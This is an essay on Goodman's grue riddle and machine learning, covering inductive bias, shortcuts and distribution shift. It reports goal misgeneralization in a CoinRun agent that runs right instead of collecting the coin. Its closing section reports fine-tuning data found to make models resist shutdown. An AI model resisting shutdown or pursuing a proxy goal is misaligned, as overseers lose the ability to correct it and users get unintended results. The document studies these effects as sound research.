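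These results are strong because they don't assume that nature is simple, but they offer less reassurance about emeralds. The bound limits how many mistakes the reasoner makes but not when she makes them, so the B user's mistakes may all come after *t*. The guarantee doesn't help a forager if a single mistake about a poisonous berry can kill her. The bound also holds only if the reasoner keeps her prior. If she responds to each failure by adopting a new "grue" with a later date, she can go on being wrong indefinitely.

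Sterkenburg raises a deeper doubt about whether simplicity contributes anything here. The proof requires only that the true rule has some weight, so it works just as well if complicated rules get more weight than simple ones. He adds that changing the universal computer behind Solomonoff's prior yields the same collection of priors as choosing the hypotheses' weights directly, as long as a computer can calculate those weights. Picking a language is therefore no more neutral than picking a prior. This objection seems correct, and it is damaging because the "20 bits" and "35 bits" in the table are the prior odds written in another notation, not measurements of the two rules.

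No machine could follow Solomonoff's method exactly, and a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam shows why. Given any program that predicts the next symbol of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always choosing a symbol to which the program gives a probability of at most 1/2. A computer can generate this sequence, but the program will never learn to predict it. So every predictor that people can run, including a neural network with its own bias towards simple rules, misses some patterns that a computer could produce.

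### Does grue matter less in larger problems?

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) accepts that the choice of vocabulary affects simplicity, but argues that it matters less as learning problems grow. He distinguishes how quickly hypotheses lengthen as a problem grows from the fixed overhead that a clumsy vocabulary adds. A language without "green" might make descriptions ten times as long. If the language allows definitions, the programmer can define "green" once and reuse it, so the only added length is that one definition. Neither change makes a manageable rate of growth unmanageable.

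He compares the grue speaker to someone whose programming language has no multiplication, only the function

F(*x*, *y*) = 17*x* − *y* − *x*² + 2*xy*.

A sensible programmer would define multiplication in terms of F and then forget about F, or switch to another language.

A standard result about learning from random examples shows how modest the cost can be. Suppose that a learner picks any rule that fits *m* examples. A rule that is wrong in more than a share ε of all cases has a chance of less than (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting them. If the learner chooses among *H* rules, the chance that any such bad rule fits is at most

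*H*(1 − ε)ᵐ.

With 2²⁰ rules, about 1,840 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure that the chosen rule is wrong in no more than 1 per cent of cases. With 2³⁵ rules, it takes about 2,870. The extra 15 bits increase the number of examples needed by roughly half, but learning is still possible.

Aaronson allows one exception: when languages differ in what they can express, descriptions can grow exponentially. Someone who had never heard of differential equations might find Newton's mechanics as unwieldy as the epicycles of older astronomy, because she could use it only through enormous tables of solutions. But "grue" and "green" can each be defined in terms of the other, so the exception doesn't apply to them.

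This is a good argument that an odd vocabulary need not seriously hinder a learner. But the learner can't use it to predict the color of emeralds, and Aaronson grants that the choice between green and grue could matter there. The result about random examples also assumes that later cases come from the same source as the examples, which he considers its most serious drawback. Emeralds first examined after *t* break that assumption, since no sample taken before *t* can include one. If anything, the argument makes the riddle harder to solve, because a learner with grue-like concepts could do well on nearly everything and so would have little reason to give them up.

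Aaronson thinks green goes with "the grain of the world" and grue against it, for reasons that have more to do with the world than with human concepts. This is close to Lewis's view of natural properties. Aaronson does not claim to explain the difference between green and grue.

### The search for a natural computer

If the choice of language matters so much, one might look for the best language. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* ranks identifying "natural" universal computers as the most important open problem in its field, and probably the hardest.

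Müller had tried a promising way to detect unnatural computers, based on the idea that they might generally be hard for other computers to imitate. For example, the computer with the string *s* built into it needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary computer. The ordinary computer needs about a million bits to imitate the one with *s* built in, because those bits have to supply *s*.

To make this precise, he imagined a random walk from computer to computer. The walk starts at any universal computer, which reads random bits. After reading some of them, the computer may treat all further input exactly as another computer would, and the walk then moves to that computer. If the walk visited each computer with a stable frequency in the long run, these frequencies would measure how natural the computers are. Averaging over the computers, weighted by these frequencies, would give a prior that depends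 on no particular language.

Müller proved that no such stable frequencies exist for the set of all universal computers. He constructed an endless chain in which each computer imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the chain may never return. The frequencies do exist for some restricted sets of computers. But if we rename the outputs of any such set by a computable rule that pairs each string with another, the renamed computers form a set that meets every condition that the original set meets. Müller argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on language will leave at least this ambiguity.

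Grue comes from such a renaming. Swapping 1 and 0 in every string from position *t* onwards turns the sequence for "always green" into the sequence for "always grue". We can detect a computer with a million random bits hidden inside it by the length of the program needed to imitate it. This test can't single out language B, because translating from A to B takes the same swap as translating from B to A. Goodman's two pairs of definitions have the same symmetry.

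In *Law without law*, Müller accepts the ambiguity and builds a theory which assumes that Solomonoff's method gives the actual chances of what an observer will see next. The theory allows any universal computer, as long as the choice stays fixed, but only results that hold for every choice count as predictions. One such prediction is that a regularity that a computer can check will very probably continue if it has held for long enough.

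He tests this result on a grue-like case with two regularities. The first is that the latest observation is a 1. The second is that the latest observation is a 1 up to observation number *N* and a 0 after that. An observer who has seen only 1s and has not yet reached *N* has seen both hold without exception. The theorem applies to both, but they cannot both continue past *N*.

Müller answers that the theorem concerns the long run, and that how long is "long enough" differs from one regularity to another. The simple regularity becomes dependable early, while the grue-like one would become dependable only well after *N*, and only if the observations had switched to 0s. This removes the contradiction, but it favours the simple regularity at *N* itself only because Müller chose an *N* that takes many bits to specify. On a computer with *N* built in, the grue-like regularity is the simple one.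 The prediction for the colour of the first emerald after *t* therefore depends on the choice of computer, and Müller himself connects the lack of a correct choice with Goodman's riddle.

### Counting only what one can measure

Scorzato thinks that all these proposals leave out measurement. He starts with a version of the trick behind Lewis's axiom "Everything is F". If we define a quantity Ξ that equals zero exactly when all of a theory's laws hold, we can write the whole theory as "Ξ = 0". Scorzato responds by asking what one can measure directly, whereas Lewis appealed to natural properties.

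Scorzato requires the result of a single direct measurement to be a central value with a convex (gap-free) range of error around it. A thermometer reading can mean "20 degrees, give or take one", but not "either about 20 or about 30, with nothing in between". Unlike Gärdenfors, he requires convexity only of directly measured quantities, and only within the small range of error of each measurement, so he avoids the problem with "fragile" and "mortal".

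Suppose a gemmologist first examines a green emerald very close to *t*, and her clock is accurate to within a minute. Her measurement of colour and time covers one small box, a narrow band of green over a two-minute interval. The box splits in two when translated into grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if she examined it just before *t* and bleen if she examined it just after. She can still find out whether things are grue by combining a colour reading with a clock reading, but on Scorzato's criterion this is an indirect measurement.

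Scorzato then defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its assumptions in their shortest equivalent formulation, in any language. Two formulations count as equivalent only if they are logically the same and agree on what can be measured and how precisely. A theory must also list the directly measurable quantities it relies on. "Ξ = 0" usually fails these requirements, because nobody can measure Ξ directly with the same precision as the original quantities. Anyone using grue in a theory has to measure colour and time and define grue from them, which makes the theory's assumptions longer. Scorzato hopes that taking the minimum over all languages will remove the dependence on any one of them. He considers that dependence fatal to using Kolmogorov complexity to judge theories.

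One objection is that somebody could build a detector for grue, like Tamara's sensor. Scorzato replies that people can choose their basic words but not what they can measure directly. If the detector secretly combines a colour sensor with a clock, its error range near *t* will still split into separate parts. Its maker could report a wider range without gaps, but the theory would then be less accurate. A detector that measured grue directly and just as precisely would need new laws of physics and at least one new measurable quantity, which would make the theory more complex. Scorzato also mentions a practical problem for Mr Grue, who often cannot find out whether anyone examined a stone before *t*.

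His example from outside physics is a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its supporters have to assume that people rarely lie, except for those who say they have lived in Bielefeld. They could shorten this by inventing the term "Ξ-people", meaning everyone except those alleged residents, and asserting that Ξ-people rarely lie. But then every survey on any subject would have to record whether each person had lived in Bielefeld, which existing surveys don't, so the new term doesn't make the theory any simpler once these extra measurements are counted.

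The proposal works well against the grue speaker of the original riddle, who agrees with everyone else about spectrometers and clocks and so has to accept that her theory needs an extra definition. It works less well against someone who has rewritten all of physics and will say that a spectrometer measures grue-hue directly and that ordinary hue is the quantity whose errors split at *t*. Scorzato's answer relies on current physics, which is also based only on evidence from before *t*.

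Scorzato would not regard this as a failure, since he aims only to describe which theories scientists take seriously. He says nobody has published a case in which his criterion disagrees with a firm scientific consensus. The criterion is hard to test strictly, though, because nobody can search every equivalent formulation of a real theory to find the shortest. He accepts that scientists instead estimate complexity from the way they already state their theories. So they measure simplicity in a vocabulary inherited from earlier successful theories, and a defender of Goodman could fairly call that entrenchment.

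## Could an AI predictor fit all the data so far with grue-like concepts?

Nothing in the data prevents this, because any rule that fits the cases seen so far has rivals that fit them equally well but give different predictions for the rest. In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed this observation into a family of results called the *no-free-lunch theorems*. These are usually taken to show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over everything that could be true.

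### Two untasted bowls

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from three yes-no features: whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright and whether it smells. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. Suppose she has tried six of them and liked none. Two kinds remain, and four rules fit everything she has tasted:

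| Rule | Seventh kind | Eighth kind | Errors if she guesses "neither is tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not tasty | not tasty | 0 |
| B | not tasty | tasty | 1 |
| C | tasty | not tasty | 1 |
| D | tasty | tasty | 2 |

Averaged over the four rules, her guess is wrong about one of the two remaining bowls. Any other guess gets the same four scores in a different order, so its average is the same. This holds even if she concludes from six bad bowls that the other two are good.

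The result is the same for larger problems. With twenty yes-no features, there are 1,048,576 kinds of case. A learner that has seen a million of them still has 48,576 to predict, and for each one exactly half of the rules that fit the data give the answer "yes".

### Hume's problem or Goodman's?

*How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* (Lauc, 2018) argues that these theorems formalise Goodman's riddle. Several researchers, including Wolpert himself, have instead described them as a formal version of Hume's argument. The proof pairs every concept C with a partner C′ that agrees with C on the training data and disagrees with it everywhere else. A learner that classifies an unseen case correctly when C is the true concept gets the same case wrong when C′ is, so its successes and failures cancel out. C′ is related to C as grue is to green, with "in the training data"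 in place of "examined before *t*". Lauc adds that the theorem shows that we can learn anything at all from the data, rather than nothing, which he takes to be Goodman's point.

He is right about the pairing, but Goodman's argument involves no averaging. Goodman needed only one rival to "green" and never suggested that the two deserved equal weight. Lauc also notes that if a learner considers only some of the possible concepts, the theorem still holds only if shuffling the cases always turns a concept in that set into one that is also in the set. Very few sets meet this condition. For example, the set of rules that depend on a single feature of the oatmeal does not. So the theorem fails under almost any restriction, and Goodman's question becomes which restriction to choose.

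Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the equal weights because a learner that starts with them can learn nothing about unseen cases, as with the nineteen-number clock. They still accept a weaker conclusion, which doesn't depend on weights, that any method that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another method does well.

Many standard methods, they point out, take a second input, a *model*, which here means the set of rules that the user is willing to consider. One common method picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the data. If the model has *H* rules and the data are *n* random examples, the expected error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most

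√(ln *H* / 2*n*).

For 2²⁰ rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. A perverse method that picks the rule with the *most* errors comes just as close to the worst rule in the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the sensible method has a justification the perverse one lacks, but that this justification is always relative to the chosen model.

This answers the claim that all learning methods are equally arbitrary, but it doesn't help to choose between green and grue. If the model contains both rules, neither makes an error before *t*, and the method has to break the tie in some other way. If the model contains only one of them, the user has already chosen between them by choosing the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model needs its own justification, and that looking for one leads back to the original problem of induction. They also say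 that neural networks fit their account less neatly, because it is hard to separate the model from the method.

### What random draws can guarantee

The formula assumes that the examples and the later cases are independent draws from one distribution, like marbles drawn from the same well-shaken bag. Under that assumption, the result is strong because it covers cases nobody has seen and doesn't require knowing the distribution. Even then, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, a "small" enough set of rules ensures that a learner does about as well on new cases as on its training data, but not that it does well on either.

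Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that one can relax the assumption to cover sources whose statistics stay constant over time, "but not much beyond". A rule could be right about every emerald examined before *t* and wrong about every other one. The guarantee holds for this rule because its error rate is zero among emeralds examined before *t*, yet someone who relies on it after *t* will be wrong every time. Engineers usually check a predictor on data they held back from training, but this does not expose the problem, because those emeralds were also examined before *t*.

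A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is later given. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give what they call a modern version of grue in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A neural network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and in every training photograph the top-left pixel happens to be red. The network may have learned to recognise cats and dogs, or it may have learned a rule that gives the right answer when that pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and the second is nearly as easy for a network to represent.

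They also work out how the guarantee weakens as the shift grows. If some kinds of case are up to a hundred times rarer in training than later, the formula requires roughly a hundred times as many examples. If a kind of case never occurs in training, no number of examples is enough.

Aaronson and colleagues consider rules that depend on only a few input features. They prove that, given enough examples, a rule that fits the training data will also do well after a shift, provided that the shift doesn't affect the features used by either that rule or the true one. A network that ignores the top-left pixel will therefore still do well when that pixel turns yellow. The theorem doesn't cover a network whose rule uses the pixel, even though it gives the same answers before the shift.

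Aaronson and colleagues trained simple models on American census data to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year. Models that used about 100 of the 711 available features scored 87.5 per cent on Californians held back from training, and models that used about 700 scored 87.6 per cent. On people in Texas, they scored 86.8 and 77.3 per cent respectively. Testing only in California would not have revealed this gap. Aaronson and colleagues present the result only as an association between using fewer features and a smaller drop in score between states, since nobody knows which features the true rule depends on.

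### Three networks that agree before *t*

In these examples, rules that agree on the training data disagree later. But a predictor could also use grue-like concepts without ever making a wrong prediction.

Imagine a network that has to report whether a stone is green or blue. Let *h* be 1 if the stone is green and 0 if it is blue. Let *s* be 1 if nobody examined the stone before *t* and 0 if somebody did. XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Grue is then

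*g* = *h* XOR *s*.

Applying XOR with *s* a second time undoes the first, so it is equally true that

*h* = *g* XOR *s*.

These two equations are Goodman's pair of definitions again, and they have the same symmetry. Now compare three networks:

- Network 1 stores *h* and reports it.
- Network 2 stores *g* and *s*, and computes *g* XOR *s* when someone asks for the colour.
- Network 3 stores *g* and reports it as if it were the colour.

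| Stone | *h* | *s* | *g* | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, examined before *t* | 1 | 0 | 1 | green | green | green |
| Blue, examined before *t* | 0 | 0 | 0 | blue | blue | blue |
| Green, not examined before *t* | 1 | 1 | 0 | green | green | blue |
| Blue, not examined before *t* | 0 | 1 | 1 | blue | blue | green |

All three networks give the same answers about stones examined before *t*. Network 3 is wrong about every other stone, and its users will find this out as soon as they check one. Network 2 stores grue but always gives the same answers as Network 1, so checking its answers can't reveal which concept it stores.

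### A label on the wrong unit

Norton argued that a science completely rewritten in terms of grue would be the same science in another notation. His argument applies to Network 2 as a whole, including the step that turns *g* back into *h*. But people also attach things to parts of a network, which can leave that step out, so the difference between *g* and *h* can matter even if it never affects the network's own answers.

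Suppose that, before *t*, an engineer looks for the part of Network 2 that detects green. She finds the unit that stores *g*. It is active for every green stone and inactive for every blue one, so she labels it "green". After *t*, the unit is active for newly examined blue stones, and her label is wrong even though the network still names every colour correctly.

A goal can go wrong in the same way. If she builds a robot that collects whatever activates this unit, it will gather green stones before *t* and blue ones afterwards. The robot could still correctly report that each new stone is blue.

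New training can have the same result. Suppose a jeweller pays 10 dollars for a blue stone and 15 for a green one, and the engineer adds an output for the price. The formula 10 + 5*g* fits every sale before *t*. After *t*, it predicts 15 dollars for a newly found blue stone and 10 for a newly found green one. The correct formula is 10 + 5(*g* XOR *s*), but no sale before *t* could have shown that *s* matters.

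A network may also store both *h* and *g*. Suppose a readout trained before *t* adds them with weights *a* and *b*, where *a* + *b* = 1. Stones examined before *t* score 1 if green and 0 if blue, whatever the weights. Stones first examined later score *a* if green and *b* if blue. For these later stones, the readout separates the colours correctly if *a* is larger, reverses them if *b* is larger, and gives every stone the same score if the weights are equal.

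An online discussion, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, raises this concern about language models. A researcher might train a readout to detect true statements, using only statements that aren't about geography. If the model also stores "true XOR about geography", the readout could pick up that feature instead and fail on statements about geography. One participant replies that basic features are more prominent in a network than such combinations (in effect, that *a* is larger than *b*), and that otherwise these failures would be far more common than they seem to be. The evidence that models store these combinations is also mixed. Another participant, testing a different model, could detect each of two features with over 90 per cent accuracy but their XOR with at most 75 per cent. Using "or" in place of XOR would give 75 per cent accuracy, since the two agree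 in three cases out of four.

### How freely representations can vary

Network 2 is hypothetical, but networks with identical outputs can differ greatly inside. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove this for a simple type of network that multiplies its input by one table of weights, W₁, to get an internal representation, then multiplies that by another, W₂, to get its output. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible table, changes the representation but leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. Braun and colleagues used this kind of freedom to arrange a network's representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs.

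They also show that robustness to small random changes in the weights forces a network to adopt a representation that reflects its task, whereas accuracy on new cases does not. This gives some reason to hope that training methods which favour robust networks would discourage roundabout arrangements like Network 2. The proofs do not cover Network 2, because they concern networks that only multiply by tables of weights, and such networks cannot produce an XOR. However, simulations of more complex networks followed the same pattern. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that these more complex networks can compute a given function using an even wider range of representations.

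*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes such a difference between networks that draw a symmetrical skull. One network represents the symmetry internally. A network trained by the conventional method usually has separate pathways for the two sides, and altering its weights makes this apparent.

A new task can also reveal a difference that doesn't show up in a network's accurate predictions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it on a few examples to output the force on a planet. A network that had already organised its knowledge around Newton's laws should have learned this easily, but the forces it output were wrong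 and implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed from one part of the data to another. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the failure occurs even after training on 20 billion tokens (units of data).

The orbit network's concepts are not grue-like, as far as anyone knows, since nothing suggests that they start applying to different things at some date. Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits accurately without using forces. But the engineer with the jeweller's prices is in a similar position to Vafa and colleagues, because in both cases the original predictions were correct and attaching a new output revealed the concepts behind them.

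### Does a camera settle the matter?

A machine gets its data through sensors, which seem to make green easier to compute than grue. A digital camera measures how much light arrives in a few bands of wavelength. In the same lighting, a green stone produces the same reading before and after *t*. If this reading is the machine's only input, the machine must give the same output both times. To compute grue, it would also need a clock or a record of past examinations.

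This breaks the symmetry, because renaming a camera's readings doesn't change what it measures. Aaronson and colleagues make the advantage precise with a machine whose two inputs are the time and whether a stone is an emerald or a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only one input, while the grue-like rule uses both, so a learner that prefers rules with fewer inputs will choose the green rule. With a sensor like Tamara's, the grue-like rule would use fewer inputs, unless we also count the clock that Scorzato argued such a sensor would need under known physics.

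But like Quine's appeal to evolution, this explains why the machine projects green without showing that it would be right to do so. A machine without a clock would predict green emeralds even if the unexamined ones were blue.

The number of inputs a rule needs also depends on what counts as an input. The first layer of a neural network usually mixes the inputs into weighted sums, so Aaronson and colleagues also consider a version of their theory that counts these sums instead of separate inputs. Grue then needs only one sum, because the stone is grue if *h* + *s* is exactly 1. To exclude grue, one must also restrict what a rule may do with a sum. It would be enough to allow only rules that check whether the sum is above some threshold, because no such rule can hold at a total of 1 but fail at both 0 and 2. That restriction is another choice of model, and if the inputs were *g* and *s*, it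 would exclude green instead.

The advantage is also small for complicated concepts. No single sensor detects cats, so a rule for recognising them might use 10,000 pixels. A rival rule that gives the opposite answer when the top-left pixel is yellow would use at most 10,001. A preference for fewer inputs therefore favours the ordinary rule only slightly. The same applies to concepts such as "true" or "harmless", which depend on many features and which no instrument measures directly.

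### Machines that can tell the date

Many predictors receive dates, or signs of them. Photographs often come with a timestamp, and even without one, the sharpness of the picture or the model of a car in the background gives some indication of the year. Text contains dates and references to recent events. A machine with such inputs can compute grue, at least approximately. Its sensors make grue more complicated than green but don't rule it out, and how much more complicated depends on how easily the machine can work out the date.

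Training on text gives green a further advantage, because the people who wrote the text sorted things by "green" and not by "grue". A language model learns from a vocabulary that reflects which predicates people have projected in the past, which is the closest a machine comes to inheriting entrenchment in Goodman's sense. But this directly affects only the input and output words, and Network 2 would use the word "green" correctly every time.

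How much the training data can rule out depends on the kind of sign. Training examples from many different years rule out changes within those years, just as the green emeralds seen so far rule out changes at earlier dates. But the data can't rule out a change tied to a yes-no feature that never varied in training, like the red pixel. A new camera or a new group of users can also serve as *s* instead of a date, as long as the machine can detect the change and never encountered it during training. The machine's response will then depend on its inductive bias.

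## Which regularities do trained neural networks project?

In most tests, a trained network projects a simple regularity that fits its examples, which makes most grue-like rules unlikely. But what is simple for a network depends on its inputs and design, so it often projects a rule that no person would have chosen.

### Simple rules come up most often

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this bias in small networks that answer yes or no from seven yes-no inputs. A rule gives an answer for each of the 2⁷ = 128 combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Without training the network, they set its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. Simple rules appeared repeatedly, whereas almost certainly no rule would have appeared twice if all had been equally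 likely. They measured a rule's complexity by writing its 128 answers as a string of 0s and 1s and calculating how far a standard method could compress it. The probability of a rule fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, much as Solomonoff's weights do.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no errors. About 18 quintillion rules (2⁶⁴) fit those 64 cases. On the other 64, the trained networks did far better than chance if the target rule was simple, and poorly if it was very complex. To check whether the bias toward simple rules was responsible, the researchers weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. Performance on simple targets then got much worse. Even with the weakened bias, the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average rule, but complex rules are so numerous that this was not enough for good performance.

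Suppose that two of such a network's seven inputs are *h*, which is 1 for a green stone, and *s*, which is 1 for a stone that nobody examined before *t*. If we list the cases by *h* and then by *s*, the rule for green is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and the rule for grue, *h* XOR *s*, is 32 zeros, 64 ones and 32 zeros. Both strings compress very well, while a typical rule looks like 128 coin tosses. The measured bias therefore explains why networks avoid patternless rules, but by this measure green is only slightly simpler than grue. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), an earlier study of such networks, notes that the string depends on the order in which one lists the cases. Listing them by *g*, which is 1 for a grue stone, and then by *s* would exchange the two strings.

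How often random networks compute a rule depends on their inputs, not on anyone's list. Random networks that received *g* and *s* would compute grue exactly as often as those that receive *h* and *s* compute green.

With ordinary inputs, there is some reason to expect a network to learn green before grue. Transformers typically learn low-order interactions before higher-order ones, according to research reviewed in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). Grue depends on how *h* and *s* combine, while green depends only on *h*. Once a network uses *h*, it is right about every stone examined before *t*, so little error remains to move it towards grue.

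None of this shows that simple rules are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the images in a standard training set. Networks memorised these labels almost perfectly. They can therefore learn a very large set of rules, so guarantees that depend on a small set do not explain why the same networks predict well when the labels are genuine. Many researchers now explain this success by a bias towards simple individual rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects an individual rule's simplicity with success on new cases, and they doubt that there could be one, since that simplicity depends on the encoding. Their objection is sound as a point about justification. Mingard and colleagues' experiment still shows that the bias helps when the target is simple, but not how often real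 targets are simple.

### Where the bias does harm

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks where networks would do better with a weaker preference for simplicity. Earlier work had traced much of this preference to the *activation function*, the formula that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Teney and colleagues searched by computer for the activation function that gave the best predictions on each task.

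In image classification, a search for activation functions that started from ReLU, the standard choice, arrived at a smooth version of it that engineers already use, and accuracy hardly improved. When the network had to answer with a number on a scale for the same images, instead of picking one of ten classes, the best activation functions were irregular and allowed networks to learn more complex rules. The search also helped on sixteen tabular data sets. Networks with ReLU usually did worse on these than decision trees, which split the data with a series of yes-no questions, and new activation functions closed the gap.

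Teney and colleagues think that tabular data is hard for standard networks because the answer can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. An office may use much less electricity on Saturday than on Friday, for example, whereas two similar photographs usually show the same kind of thing. Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output goes up and down along a straight line between two training examples. Grue counts as complex by this measure, since its colour jumps at *t*. But the rule for the office also has a jump, and a bias strong enough to exclude every jump would exclude the real ones too.

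### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is an easily detected feature that predicts the right answer in training but isn't what people wanted the network to learn. In one well-known task from 2020, a network sorts pictures of birds into water birds and land birds. Most of the water birds appear against water, so a network can score well by using the background, but it may then misclassify a duck in a field. Dasgupta and Grant found in 2022 that networks favour some features over others and tend to classify new cases by overall likeness to the training examples rather than by a rule that picks out the relevant feature. As a result, the brightness of the sky behind a truck can affect whether a network classifies the truck as an obstacle.

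Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out when a network should give up a shortcut. They compare rules by the total number of bits needed to describe the training answers:

total = *L* + *N* × *d*.

A rule's total in bits is *L* + *Nd*, where *L* is the length of the rule, *N* is the number of training examples, and *d* is the number of extra bits the rule needs per example compared with the best possible predictor. If a rule based on colour is 200 bits long and needs 0.3 extra bits per image, while one based on shape is 5,000 bits long and needs 0.1, the colour rule has the lower total below 24,000 images and the shape rule has the lower total above that.

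To test a theory that predicts when networks switch from one feature to another as training data increases, researchers trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above five. The digits were coloured, and the colour often but not always went with the answer. Networks relied on colour when they had few images and on shape when they had more. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. In some versions, small patterns along one edge of the images also helped to predict the answer. Given enough data, the networks switched from shape to these patterns, so more data first moved them towards the human rule of judging by shape and then away from it. The theory treats each switch as sudden, but the networks switched gradually.

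More data can move a network off a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes fails in training. If colour had matched the right answer in every image, neither rule would have wasted any bits, and the colour rule would have kept its 4,800-bit lead however many images the network saw. Green and grue likewise fit all observations before *t* equally well, so a learner of this kind stays with whichever rule is shorter for it. This favours green, because grue takes longer to describe with ordinary inputs. But the same preference keeps a network on a shortcut that never fails in training and is simpler than the human concept.

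### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment with the video game CoinRun became the standard example of this. The player starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

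They ran similar tests with mazes:

| Training | Test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|
| A coin at the right-hand end of the level | The coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Cheese in the top right corner of a maze | The cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| A yellow line, placed at random in a maze | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the yellow gem |
| Points for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

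In the third test, the agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it projected colour rather than shape. The toddlers in Linda Smith's experiment usually chose by shape. "Yellow" and "line" are both ordinary predicates, and the training mazes gave the agent no reason to prefer either.

A follow-up called *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that the agent could ignore the coin almost completely. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a program that only chose at random among moves to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent may have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

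Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably if the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. A few examples are enough if they separate the two goals. No such examples exist for green and grue before *t*. Even in a game, the designer has to think of the rival goal before she can supply examples that rule it out.

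Going to the right is hardly an artificial goal. "The reward is at the coin" and "The reward is at the right-hand end" both use well-entrenched predicates, so by Goodman's rule neither would override the other when they conflict in the new levels. People expect the agent to pursue the coin because they know what coins are for in games, but nothing in the agent's training conveyed that.

### Old bird names

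Similar surprises occur in language models after *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it took on a nineteenth-century persona when asked about other subjects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one of only a few dozen known cases in which training data changed a model's behaviour in an apparently unrelated area.

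Two rules fit the bird names equally well. One is to answer everything like someone from the nineteenth century, and the other is to answer that way only about birds and like a modern person about everything else. Someone who wanted old bird names would presumably have intended the second rule, but it is built like grue, with "about birds" in place of "examined before *t*". A learner that avoids gerrymandered rules would choose the first. If this is what happened, the model's mistake and its resistance to grue have the same source. But which rule is simpler depends on where the learner starts, and the second is arguably the smaller change here because the model already answered like a modern person before the fine-tuning.

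Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find more such data. It produced 6,575 sets of about 150 questions and answers each. Training on each set raised the rate of one of eight behaviours, including the nineteenth-century persona, resisting shutdown and acting distressed. One set contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responded to criticism by apologising repeatedly. The search used a single small model, but 72 per cent of the sets, and 85 per cent of those for the nineteenth-century persona, had the same effect on all five other models tested.

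Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then read some of the data and tried to choose a behaviour that it would cause. They were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 per cent on the same sets, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the sets caused. If only the behaviour the search had targeted counts as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

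The researchers searched for data that would surprise people, so the failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary training data. The effects were often modest, and some did not recur when the researchers repeated the training. But the results suggest that different models tend to project some of the same regularities, and that people find these regularities hard to recognise even when they read the data. The sets that surprised the largest number of automated judges carried over less reliably between models, and 53 per cent of them affected all five.

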